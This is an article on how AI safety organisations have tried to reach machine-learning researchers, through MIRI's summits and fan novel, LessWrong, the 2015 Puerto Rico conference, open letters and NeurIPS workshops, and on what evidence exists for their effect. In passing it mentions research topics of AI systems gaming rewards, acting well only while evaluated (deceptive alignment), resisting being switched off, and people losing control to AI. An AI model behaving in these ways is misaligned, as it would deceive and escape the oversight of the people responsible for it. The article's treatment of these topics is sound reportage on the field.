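# Outreach by AI safety organisations to machine-learning researchers: channels, effects and side effects

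## Who is trying to reach whom, and what outreach is meant to change

AI safety organisations reach out to machine-learning (ML) researchers to make them aware of the risks of AI, to persuade them that the risks are serious, or to draw them into work on reducing those risks. Organisations whose stated purpose is to reduce large-scale risks from AI include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI. ML researchers are people in universities or companies who study systems that learn from data, whether or not their research concerns safety. Since the 2000s the organisations have tried summits, books, blogs, conference workshops, grants and private conversations, all on the assumption that researchers who accept the case for concern will build AI differently.

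### Two communities

For a long time the two groups had little to do with each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend, to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Many who took up Yudkowsky's ideas published on the web forum LessWrong and found work in non-profits. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded them as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared the academics' suspicion to what one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

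The safety researchers kept their distance too. When Krueger asked those outside universities why they did not publish in ML venues, they tended to answer that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write ML papers, or that they were too busy. Some also thought publishing was too slow for a field that changes by the month. These are the impressions of a few well-placed people and not a count, but they explain why safety ideas were not going to reach ML researchers through the journals and conferences they already read, and so why outreach had to be organised.

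The division between AI safety and machine-learning research is much less sharp now. Saphra calls safety a very hot topic among students, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Some companies belong to both fields. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the safety field's new organisations, but both are also frontier laboratories, companies that train the most capable AI models, and their staff are among the people safety organisations most want to reach.

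### The conferences, and what they do for a career

Outside the frontier laboratories, the usual way to identify leading ML researchers is to look at who publishes at three annual conferences: the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In computer science, conferences often carry more prestige than journals. Authors submit finished papers by a deadline, other researchers review them, and authors whose papers are accepted present them at the conference. Each conference also has workshops, which are smaller, less formal meetings on a single subject.

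NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have all become very large. NeurIPS (2025) counted about 26,400 registrants for its 2025 meeting, up from 1,354 in 2010, and accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions. ICML (2026) had 20,456 people in Seoul on its opening day in July, after general registration sold out for the first time, and accepted 6,552 of 24,661 papers. ICLR (2026) drew 9,954 participants from 80 countries. Workshop slots are also scarce, and NeurIPS (2026) accepted only 102 of 454 valid proposals for its December 2026 meeting in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta.

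A paper at one of these meetings is valuable to its author. The best estimate of the career benefit comes from *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026), which uses ICLR's public record of both accepted and rejected submissions. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020, it compares accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar referee scores, demographics and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years, with the largest effect among students and postdocs. The comparison assumes that the two groups' careers would otherwise have run in parallel. It defines top firms as Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, so it does not count a move to OpenAI or Anthropic.

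Employers appear to treat publication at ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS as a sign of research ability. One advertisement for research scientists on the NeurIPS website asks for a strong publication record at these conferences or an equivalent, and Semafor, reporting from the 2023 NeurIPS meeting, found technology companies and trading firms competing for the same recruits. Publishing at general ML venues may also bring more citations. *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) estimates that a paper on natural language processing (NLP) collects 75 to 118% more citations at a general ML venue than it would at an NLP conference. Language-model researchers have accordingly been moving to the general venues, so the three conferences draw a wider range of researchers than they did ten years ago.

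Career pressure brings thousands of machine-learning researchers to the same conferences, where they are easier to reach, but it can also discourage them from changing what they work on. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, calculated that AI faculty now average more than 4.5 papers a year each, about double the rate of a decade earlier, and described heavy pressure on doctoral students to publish in the top venues. A student who spends a year on a question that reviewers do not recognise may have more trouble finding a job, however good the argument for the question was.

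Outreach through academic publishing will tend to reach researchers before they join a large company and miss some of them afterwards. Miserocchi and colleagues found that five years after moving to a top firm, researchers publish roughly 57% less than those who moved into tenure-track posts. Transformer reports that since about 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind have tightened control over what staff may publish.

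### Field-building, and the line between safety and capabilities

Outreach is one part of field-building, the work of enlarging a research field through training, events, grants and recruitment. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide from a non-profit that itself does this work, lists fellowships, university groups, shared offices and grantmaking among the forms of field-building. A course for students who already want to work on safety is field-building but not outreach, which would include talking to a computer-vision professor who has never considered the subject. Outreach can be direct, presenting the case about AI risk, or indirect, spreading ideas that the organisers expect to make people receptive to that case later.

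AI safety organisations usually ask researchers to move some effort from capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, to safety research. The two are hard to separate. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably helps with alignment and also makes a better product.

Wording alone can change survey results. A 2016 survey of ML researchers defined safety research as work aimed primarily at minimising risks, beyond whatever better capabilities would achieve anyway, and 47% of respondents wanted it to have more priority. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked a similar question in 2019, and 68% wanted more priority for safety research. Their definition was broader and covered making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at doing what the operator intends, which few engineers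 would oppose. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the change of definition may account for some of the 21-point rise, so it would be a mistake to credit all of it to persuasion.

### Why researchers are worth reaching

The case for approaching researchers starts with the decisions they control. They choose which problems to work on, and professors also shape what their doctoral students study, so a professor who changes direction can lead several students to do the same. Researchers also judge each other's work. ICLR (2026) relied on 18,054 reviewers, who wrote 76,139 reviews. Reviewers' opinion of what counts as a real contribution determines which topics can support a career. If they think safety papers are speculation, a young researcher has good reason to avoid the subject.

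Researchers can also pressure their employers, because they are hard to replace. The standard example is Project Maven, a US Department of Defense computer-vision project that Google worked on. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against it, and Google decided not to renew the contract. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors the following year, 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

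It is easy to read too much into that last figure, because people can promise in a questionnaire to resign without having to follow through. Only 524 of the 3,030 people contacted (17%) answered any part of the survey, so there may be non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from people who do not. Zhang and colleagues checked for this and saw no worrying level of it overall, but respondents were less cited and more likely to work in universities than non-respondents. The threats that would affect an AI company are those from researchers in industry. Autonomous weapons are also a concrete use that many researchers already opposed, whereas safety organisations mostly want them to worry about systems that do not exist yet.

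### From contact to practice

Whatever the channel, outreach works only if a sequence of things happens. Someone contacts a researcher. The researcher pays attention, changes a belief, and then changes a project or a job. Finally, that change alters how somebody builds an AI system. Each step loses people, and the losses multiply. If $N$ is the number contacted and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are the shares who get through the four later steps, the number who reach the end is

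$$E = N \times a \times b \times c \times d$$

Take an invented case in which an organisation writes to 1,000 researchers and invites them to an online talk.

| Step | Share who pass (invented) | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the invitation | | 1,000 |
| Attend the talk | 30% | 300 |
| Change a belief about AI risk | 50% | 150 |
| Change a project or job | 10% | 15 |
| Alter how a system is built | 20% | 3 |

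Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 researchers attend a talk and half of them are convinced. If 10% of those 150 then change their work, and a fifth of those 15 go on to affect how anyone builds AI, the final number is three. A questionnaire handed out after the talk would correctly show that half the audience had changed their minds, which would be a remarkable result for any talk, but it would not measure the later steps. Convincing all 300 would raise the final number from three to six. Raising the share of convinced people who change their work from 10% to 30% would raise it to nine, and that share probably depends more on jobs, supervisors and money than on the speaker's eloquence.

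The arithmetic counts everyone equally, though one of the three might direct a team of a hundred. Some people skip a step, as when a researcher takes up a safety problem because a grant pays for it and never changes an opinion. A talk about how powerful AI could become may even make a few people want to build it. Still, the model explains why most of the available numbers describe the early steps, at the top of the table. Organisers can count attendance and ask about beliefs in an afternoon, while the last step takes years and often happens inside a company that publishes little about it.

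The counterfactual effect of outreach is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If nine of the fifteen people who changed their work would have done so anyway, perhaps because a colleague persuaded them or because ChatGPT alarmed them, the talk changed the work of only six. Applying the same 20% at the last step leaves about one person in a thousand.

80,000 Hours estimates how many AI safety careers are attributable to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now hold full-time safety roles. If the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The reasoning is sound, but the 10% is an assumption. At 2% the answer would be about 20 careers, and the alumni count gives no reason to prefer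 either percentage. 80,000 Hours also puts the whole field at "over a thousand" full-time people in 2025, which would make an implausibly large share of them BlueDot alumni unless the two figures use different dates or different definitions of a safety role.

Surveys of people already in the field have a related weakness because they leave out people who were contacted but lost interest. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, asked several hundred people in the field what had shaped their path, and over 60% named a specific field-building project among the most important factors. This is decent evidence that such projects matter to those who join, but it doesn't show what fraction of the people contacted ever joined.

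### Researchers, the public and governments

Campaigns aimed at voters or legislators try to change the rules under which companies work, or to make it more politically damaging to ignore a risk, and can succeed without changing any researcher's opinion. For years the safety field put little effort into them. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a discussion held largely in private among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly, partly because the participants thought a small number of capable people could solve the problem quietly. Outreach to the public and outreach to researchers overlap, since a podcast for the general public may be a future researcher's first contact with the subject, and a public letter has more influence when well-known researchers sign it.

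AI safety outreach grew from a small circle into a wider campaign over about two decades. Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, initially to create a friendly, self-improving AI themselves. The institute held its first Singularity Summit in 2006 and, according to Timelines, took the name MIRI in 2013. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* and the Future of Life Institute began. A conference in Puerto Rico followed in 2015. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in 2016, the same year that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made AI safety a focus of its grants. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Within a year, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter that set off calls for a pause in AI development, and 28 countries had signed a declaration on AI at Bletchley Park in England.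 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017. The field-building groups Kairos and Constellation estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 new safety researchers in 2026 alone.

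## Summits, books and blogs

The simplest way to reach technical people is to broadcast, by holding events or publishing material for anyone interested. Most of the audience does nothing more, but a few people write in, give money or apply for a job. Reaching one more reader costs almost nothing, so broadcasting suits a small group with an unfamiliar idea, though the group has little control over who its audience is. The Singularity Institute, which became MIRI in 2013, relied on broadcasting for much of its first decade and then published an unusually frank review of its outreach.

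### The Singularity Summits

The institute founded the Singularity Summit in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and technology starts to change extremely fast. The institute ran the first summit, a one-day event at Stanford, with the university's Symbolic Systems Program. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, forwarded the press release to a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical future technology, who already took superintelligence seriously, and urged them to reserve seats quickly.

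Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a summit every year until 2012. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended the 2009 summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, an archive of the talks, describes the regular audience as over 800 "scientists, entrepreneurs, academics, and other thinkers", but does not give the number who worked on AI.

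Some speakers at the Singularity Summit were established AI researchers. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks spoke in 2007, and Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter spoke in 2009. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind. But the 2010 programme also included talks on a mouse that regrows tissue, the future of energy, and scientific consensus, the last by the magician James Randi. An ML researcher in the audience would have heard AI risk presented as one futurist topic among many, which probably didn't help persuade anyone who already suspected it was science fiction.

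The best candidate for a lasting effect on the field is a textbook. Norvig and Stuart Russell published the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in December 2009, and according to Timelines Wiki it was the first edition to mention Yudkowsky and "Friendly AI", the institute's term for advanced AI that stays safe and beneficial. Norvig had spoken at the summit two years earlier, which may have led to the mention, but he or Russell could just as easily have come across the ideas in print. If the summit did play a part, its effect on Norvig probably mattered more than its effect on several hundred ticket-holders, because students all over the world learn AI from that book.

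In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) credited its public outreach, especially the summits, with bringing its mission to thousands of people and enlarging its networks. By then it had sold the summit to Singularity University and was shifting its effort to mathematical research.

### Essays on reasoning and a Harry Potter novel

Yudkowsky had meanwhile been trying a less direct approach. He wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog the economist Robin Hanson launched in 2006, before founding LessWrong in February 2009. His main work from those years was the Sequences, a very long series of essays on how to reason well. In 2010 he began serialising online *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel in which Harry, brought up on science, investigates magic by experiment. Some of the Sequences deal with AI, but most of the essays and nearly all of the novel are about thinking clearly.

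Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, explained the reasoning behind this in early 2014, in the outreach part of the institute's self-assessment, *2013 in Review*. In the institute's first years, Yudkowsky argued directly for research on controlling superintelligence. The people who responded were interested in future technology, and when Yudkowsky explained basic steps of the argument, their replies resembled "the output of a free association task". The essays and the novel were meant to attract people who wanted to improve their own reasoning, in the hope that some would later be able to follow the argument about AI.

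MIRI calls the obstacle inferential distance, the gap between what most people already know and the ideas they would need to see why a conclusion follows. To accept the case for working on superintelligence, a listener has to believe that machines could become far more capable than people, that this could happen soon enough to matter, and that research done now would help. The listener also has to accept two less familiar ideas. The orthogonality thesis holds that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, including one that people would find pointless or horrible. The idea of convergent instrumental values is that nearly any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

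Suppose, purely for illustration, that a listener has an 80% chance of accepting each of these five steps, independently of the others. The chance of accepting all five is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

If a listener already accepts three of the five steps, the speaker has to convince them of only two, and the chance of success rises to $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Real beliefs are not independent, and a listener who rejects one step may stop listening to the rest. Still, the calculation shows why a half-hour talk might fail with strangers but succeed with a prepared audience, even if it is delivered equally well.

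### What MIRI could trace in 2013

MIRI did much less direct outreach in 2013 than in earlier years, but enough for a comparison. Muehlhauser estimated the audience figures for talks from memory.

| Activity | Reach | Result that MIRI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Talks at Stanford, Oxford and Facebook | About 40, 30 and 20 people | None, beyond contact with existing supporters |
| Talks at the technology companies Quixey and Heroku | About 40 and 15 people | None, beyond contact with existing supporters |
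| Talks at the Effective Altruism Summit | About 50 people | Some donations |
| Two events in the San Francisco Bay Area | About 65 and 75 people | Contact with existing supporters, no major press stories |
| Conversations about superintelligence at networking events | No count | "Negligible value" |
| Online review of a book that describes MIRI's work | About 8,500 page views in a month | At least 20 sales of the book |
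| Paperbacks of the novel's first 17 chapters | More than 2,500 copies | An estimated 100 to 400 people a month continuing online |

The Effective Altruism Summit brought together people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them already took global catastrophes seriously, and MIRI thought the talks there succeeded because this audience needed less background. At the networking events, MIRI's staff tried several ways of presenting their material and concluded that people new to these ideas needed too much background.

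MIRI gave the paperbacks to schools, universities and companies. The books ended in the middle of chapter 17, so a reader who wanted to continue would go to that chapter on the website. The estimate of 100 to 400 people a month is based on chapter 17 getting far more visits than the chapters around it. This is a clever measure because it records what readers did instead of relying on their memory. The upper end looks high, though, because at 400 a month the new arrivals would outnumber the paperbacks within seven months. Either each copy had several readers or some of the visitors reached chapter 17 by another route.

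The failure of the talks is weaker evidence than it looks. About 145 people attended the five talks at universities and companies. If one listener in a hundred would eventually have donated or done research, the chance of seeing no result at all would be

$$0.99^{145} \approx 0.23$$

Finding no successes is evidence only against a success rate much above 2%, and only if MIRI would have heard about a success by January 2014. A 2% rate would be very good for a lecture. Muehlhauser had not strongly expected results so soon, but still treated their absence as some evidence that the talks had failed.

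### Where helpers came from

MIRI preferred the novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, mainly because Muehlhauser had found that it was the most common starting point for people who went on to help MIRI's mission. When someone first did something useful for the mission, such as donating or doing research, he usually asked how they had become involved and traced the story back to the beginning. The Sequences were the second most common starting point.

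Like surveys of people already in the field, this record shows which routes helpers took but leaves out everyone who read the novel and did nothing further. Suppose 20 new helpers name the novel and one names a talk. If 100,000 people had read the novel, 0.02% of them would have become helpers. One helper among 145 listeners at the talk would be about 0.7%, roughly 35 times as high. The novel would top the list of first contacts even though listeners were far more likely than readers to become helpers.

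That would not make talks the better investment. A novel can keep attracting readers for years at no extra cost, while every talk takes a day of the speaker's time, so an organisation needs to know the number of helpers gained per hour or per dollar. MIRI's record doesn't include that figure either, though the novel's cost certainly included Yudkowsky's time, since MIRI kept paying his salary during the writing. The comparison also favoured the novel because it had been online for nearly four years when Muehlhauser wrote the review, while some of the talks were only months old.

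MIRI thought the novel worked partly because it filtered for people who care about reasoning. If so, some of those people might have found their way to AI safety anyway. Sending the paperbacks to a randomly chosen half of a list of universities, and later comparing the number of applicants from each half, would have helped to show how many people applied because of the novel.

It is also unclear how many of the helpers were ML researchers. MIRI counted donations and research together, and Timelines Wiki credits the novel with introducing at least four major donors of 2013 to MIRI. A 2020 Open Philanthropy survey, written up by Eli Rose, covers more people but doesn't settle the question either, because the funder invited people it already thought promising for work on humanity's long-term future. Among 217 accounts of how respondents first encountered effective altruism or related ideas,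 79 involved a friend or other personal contact. The remaining 64% began with things like books, websites and classes, so impersonal channels clearly could introduce people to these ideas. But the median respondent was 20 at the time. These channels seem to have been good at reaching students, who could still choose a field, and the surveys give little evidence that they influenced established professors.

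In early 2013 MIRI posted a draft of a mathematical result on its blog, and within hours Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and several other professional mathematicians had commented on it. By MIRI's account, a mathematician with the right background can understand a clearly stated problem and want to work on it without sharing MIRI's views about its importance. Commenting on a proof is also a much smaller step than changing one's research programme.

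### Forums, newsletters and laboratory blogs

In 2018 the LessWrong team opened the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site than LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs both sites, wrote in a late 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, that before the forum opened, anyone who wanted to learn about alignment depended on conversations with a few researchers around MIRI and Paul Christiano, who was developing a separate approach. Lightcone estimates that learning the subject from public material took more than 200 hours in 2017, if it was possible at all, and 20 to 30 hours by 2020. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, judged that the forum had raised the field's teaching material from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

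Readership has grown a great deal. LessWrong had about 4.2 million unique users and 22 million page views in 2025, its busiest year so far. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published on its own website in April 2025, drew about 5 million users and 10 million page views that year. Chatbots now appear to send LessWrong hundreds or thousands of visitors a day, so some people arrive without looking for it. Web analytics count browsers and devices more reliably than people. They don't record users' professions, and the user totals count a daily reader the same as someone who visited once.

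Lightcone accepts that traffic figures fall far short of showing a large positive effect. It expects most of LessWrong's influence to come through a very small number of readers in important positions, and claims that the site's ideas have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. This is a reasonable way for a broadcast to work, since one reader who goes on to run a laboratory can matter far more than the average reader. But the theory was also convenient for Lightcone, which was asking for $3 million, because a few famous readers can be used to justify the site however much traffic it gets. Influencing those readers also doesn't guarantee that they will build AI more safely.

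The testimonials in the appeal are more informative because they concern particular posts. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called Alex Zhu's 2018 explanation of Christiano's research agenda a major factor in eventually coming to work on that agenda. But most of the testimonials come from people already working on or near alignment, so they are better evidence that the forum influences what people in the field work on than that it recruits sceptics from outside.

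Newsletters and laboratory blogs are more likely to reach those sceptics, because ML researchers have professional reasons to read them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes *Import AI*, a newsletter that summarises new papers. One recent issue covered a benchmark for programming Chinese AI chips and a study of whether AI scientists report uncertainty honestly. Someone who subscribes for news about chips will also come across the study. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, publish on their own site, and other researchers can read their work for the techniques, whatever they think about the risk of catastrophe.

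Informal publication is normal throughout machine learning. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before they are presented at a conference. However, a former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances. If that is typical, laboratory blogs may well leave out some of the findings that would worry readers most.

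### A separate literature

LessWrong brought people into the field and then gave them somewhere to publish. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes web forums as part of the online community-building that, along with forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, developed and spread the field's ideas. Critics think this arrangement let safety researchers avoid people who would have told them they were wrong. According to Transformer, ideas don't get proper scrutiny and research concentrates on a few favoured topics, partly because the researchers, their funders and their friends belong to the same small circle.

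Blogs have done some damage to the field's reputation. LessWrong carries alignment research next to posts on transhumanism and on LessWrong itself, and Krueger warned its users that some established academics place them at the peak of "mount stupid", where confidence is highest and knowledge lowest. New members of the Alignment Forum need the trust of existing members, and the moderators do not consider a job in alignment sufficient. Transformer also reports that some researchers in natural language processing are frustrated that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a model, pay too little attention to mainstream venues and so duplicate work by rediscovering existing methods.

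In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers to test whether the field checks its results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. The sample is small (the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from 0 to about 28%), and one person did all the coding. The pilot also has no comparison group of ordinary ML papers, so the lack of checking can't simply be attributed to the forums. Many fields would probably do badly on the same test.

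Defenders of the forums reply that academic review would have been slow and often poor. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Overworked reviewers have also been giving papers to ChatGPT, to the point that ICML added a statement to its ethics page condemning the practice.

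The better reply is that academia would not have rewarded much of this work. MIRI complained in 2013 that strategic research on AI risk often failed to attract academic interest because it was interdisciplinary, speculative and dependent on assumptions that other researchers did not share. Lightcone contends that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else. It cites Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*, about how people might gradually lose control to AI systems. Christiano had a blog but published the essay only on the Alignment Forum, and probably no ML conference in 2019 would have accepted it.

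This defence works better for early, speculative arguments, which need somewhere to develop before anyone can test them, than for experiments on existing models, which conference reviewers know how to judge. Some of the arguments have reached academic research anyway. One example is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only while it is under evaluation. Navaie, of Lancaster University, takes the idea from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that Hubinger and colleagues also published as a series of forum posts.

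It is hard to tell how often this happens, because literature surveys tend to miss the forums. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed only peer-reviewed research and acknowledged that this excluded LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which it called central platforms for certain communities. *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020*, a LessWrong post, describes a database built from about 350 papers by adding safety papers that cited at least three of them. The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers, but this method under-represents blog posts.

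Plenty of safety research now goes through peer review. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found 97.1% at ML and language-processing venues. The rest were at three ethics venues, so the percentage doesn't measure how much work stays on forums. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the papers, while the catastrophic risks cited in the field's public case were almost absent. An ML researcher who reads only conference papers will learn the methods of AI safety but very little of the argument that led many people to develop them.

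## Academic conferences, workshops and grants

AI safety organisations have also worked through institutions that ML researchers already respect, using invited meetings, conference workshops, prizes and research grants. Unlike a blog, a meeting lets sceptics hear the argument from people whose judgement they trust and question them over dinner. Researchers can list a workshop paper or a prize on their CVs, and a grant pays for a student's time, which often determines whether a project happens. However, these channels reach far fewer people than a popular website, and the organisers have to choose whom to invite.

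### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, set the pattern for later meetings with a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It invited about 80 people from AI research, industry, economics, law and ethics. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers excluded the press and followed the Chatham House rule, so nobody could share a participant's remarks without permission. Researchers could therefore take the idea of dangerous AI seriously at the meeting without having to defend it in the press afterwards.

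People had a reason to accept their invitations because the scientific committee included DeepMind's founders (Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Norvig, Russell, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Francesca Rossi, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The institute, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge provided money and organisational help.

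The programme reached its most contentious subject after a day and a half of other sessions. A morning of overview talks was followed by more than two hours for discussion on the beach and a session on AI and jobs. The next morning, speakers debated whether and when anyone would build human-level AI, and the organisers asked them to leave aside whether machines would have goals. That afternoon's session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had talks by Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and Bart Selman, an AI professor at Cornell. Yudkowsky and Legg sat on the panel. The schedule gave newcomers time to work through the earlier steps of the argument first, which a half-hour talk could not have done.

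By the end of the conference, "essentially everyone" had signed an open letter calling for research to make AI more robust and beneficial, according to the institute's review of the year (Conn, 2015). Russell, Daniel Dewey of Oxford and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped to run the institute, wrote the first drafts of the letter and the accompanying research-priorities document. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, recorded that the letter came out shortly after the conference and gathered more than 5,000 signatures.

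Musk then announced a $10 million gift for research grants. The institute received nearly 300 applications, and on 1 July it awarded 37 teams a total of $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Musk and another guest, Ilya Sutskever, helped to found OpenAI that December.

### How new was the subject to the guests?

Conn claims that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference, and contrasts this with the nearly unanimous signing at the end. The contrast is misleading because it compares AI researchers in general with a group of 80 invited guests, many of whom had thought about safety for years.

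Of the 79 people named in the caption to the Future of Life Institute's group photograph, at least 18 were the institute's local organisers or belonged to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Cambridge centre. Horvitz and Selman had already co-chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Hassabis, Legg and Norvig had all spoken at the Singularity Summits. The conference may well have changed some minds, but nobody recorded what the guests believed when they arrived.

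Conn's claim is probably right as a description of the whole field. It fits Krueger's recollection that most academics regarded the alignment community as very fringe. But Conn gives no figures, and "thinking about AI safety" could mean anything from testing software properly to worrying about human extinction.

The signatures are also weak evidence of what people believed, since few engineers would object to robust and beneficial AI. In July 2015 more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed another of the institute's letters, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Yann LeCun of Facebook signed it, although he has long been among the best-known critics of the idea that AI could escape human control.

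The grant applications are better evidence, because writing one takes days. But academics are good at describing their existing work in a funder's terms. The grants' effect on research depends on what the 37 teams would have studied without the money. Someone with the full list of applicants could partly estimate this by comparing what funded and rejected teams published over the next ten years, as Miserocchi and colleagues did with the careers of accepted and rejected ICLR authors.

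The institute followed up at the conferences. In 2015 Russell spoke to about 500 people at AAAI, and Richard Mallah ran a booth at ICML where he talked with hundreds of researchers. Victoria Krakovna arranged two dinners in the San Francisco Bay Area for researchers and grant-holders. One of the institute's grants paid for an experimental workshop in September 2016, at which the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques, gave ML researchers most of its standard workshop and then a day of discussion about alignment. From February 2018 the centre and MIRI ran a successor about nine times a year, with around 15 participants instead of 23 to leave more time for one-to-one conversations.

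### Papers, principles and letters

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described five problems that an ML researcher could start on without having an opinion about superintelligence: avoiding harmful side effects, stopping a system from gaming its reward, supervising it when human feedback is expensive, letting it explore safely, and coping with situations unlike its training data. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google, wrote the paper with four co-authors, including Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both been in Puerto Rico.

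In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a larger meeting at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed in 1975 on limits for genetic engineering. The meeting produced 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90% of participants. This threshold made it easy for prominent people to sign the list, but principles with such broad support are unlikely to require much of those who sign them.

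The expert letters of 2023 were less cautious. In March the institute called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *CAIS Field Building*, hundreds of experts and public figures supported the statement. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After that it was hard to call the concern disreputable, though such letters don't provide doctoral students with projects or salaries.

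### A workshop, a social and a competition

NeurIPS 2022 had three kinds of safety event, and together they show how outreach can fit into an ordinary academic conference.

To hold a workshop, researchers send the conference a proposal, which goes through its own review. For 2026, NeurIPS assigned each proposal at least two reviewers, who judged its scientific merit, likely impact, speakers and organisation, and limited each workshop to eight organisers. A successful team gets a room, audio equipment, poster boards and five conference registrations, according to NeurIPS's guidance, and some teams have raised outside money to bring in speakers. The conference supplies the venue and its name, which a small non-profit would find hardest to buy.

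Hendrycks, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, set out a seven-hour programme for the 2022 event, with six half-hour talks, two poster sessions and a panel. They divided the subject into four parts:

- robustness, or reliability under attack and in unusual conditions
- monitoring, which includes detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour
- alignment
- systemic safety, which covers wider problems such as cyberattacks and poor decisions by institutions

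The workshop's organisers believed it was the first at a top ML conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the danger of human extinction or another disaster from which humanity could never recover.

Most of the posters would have fitted in elsewhere at NeurIPS. Of about 130, around 40 had "robust" or "adversarial" in their titles, while five had a form of "align". Adversarial research, which usually involves altering an input, such as an image, so that a model gets it wrong, was already popular, and people working on it could bring a poster to the safety workshop without changing their research. Titles are a crude guide, since one of the "adversarial" posters, about attacking Go-playing programs, was by Gleave and other safety researchers. Four posters had "side effects" in their titles, six years after *Concrete Problems* proposed the topic, which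 suggests that at least part of its agenda had become ordinary research.

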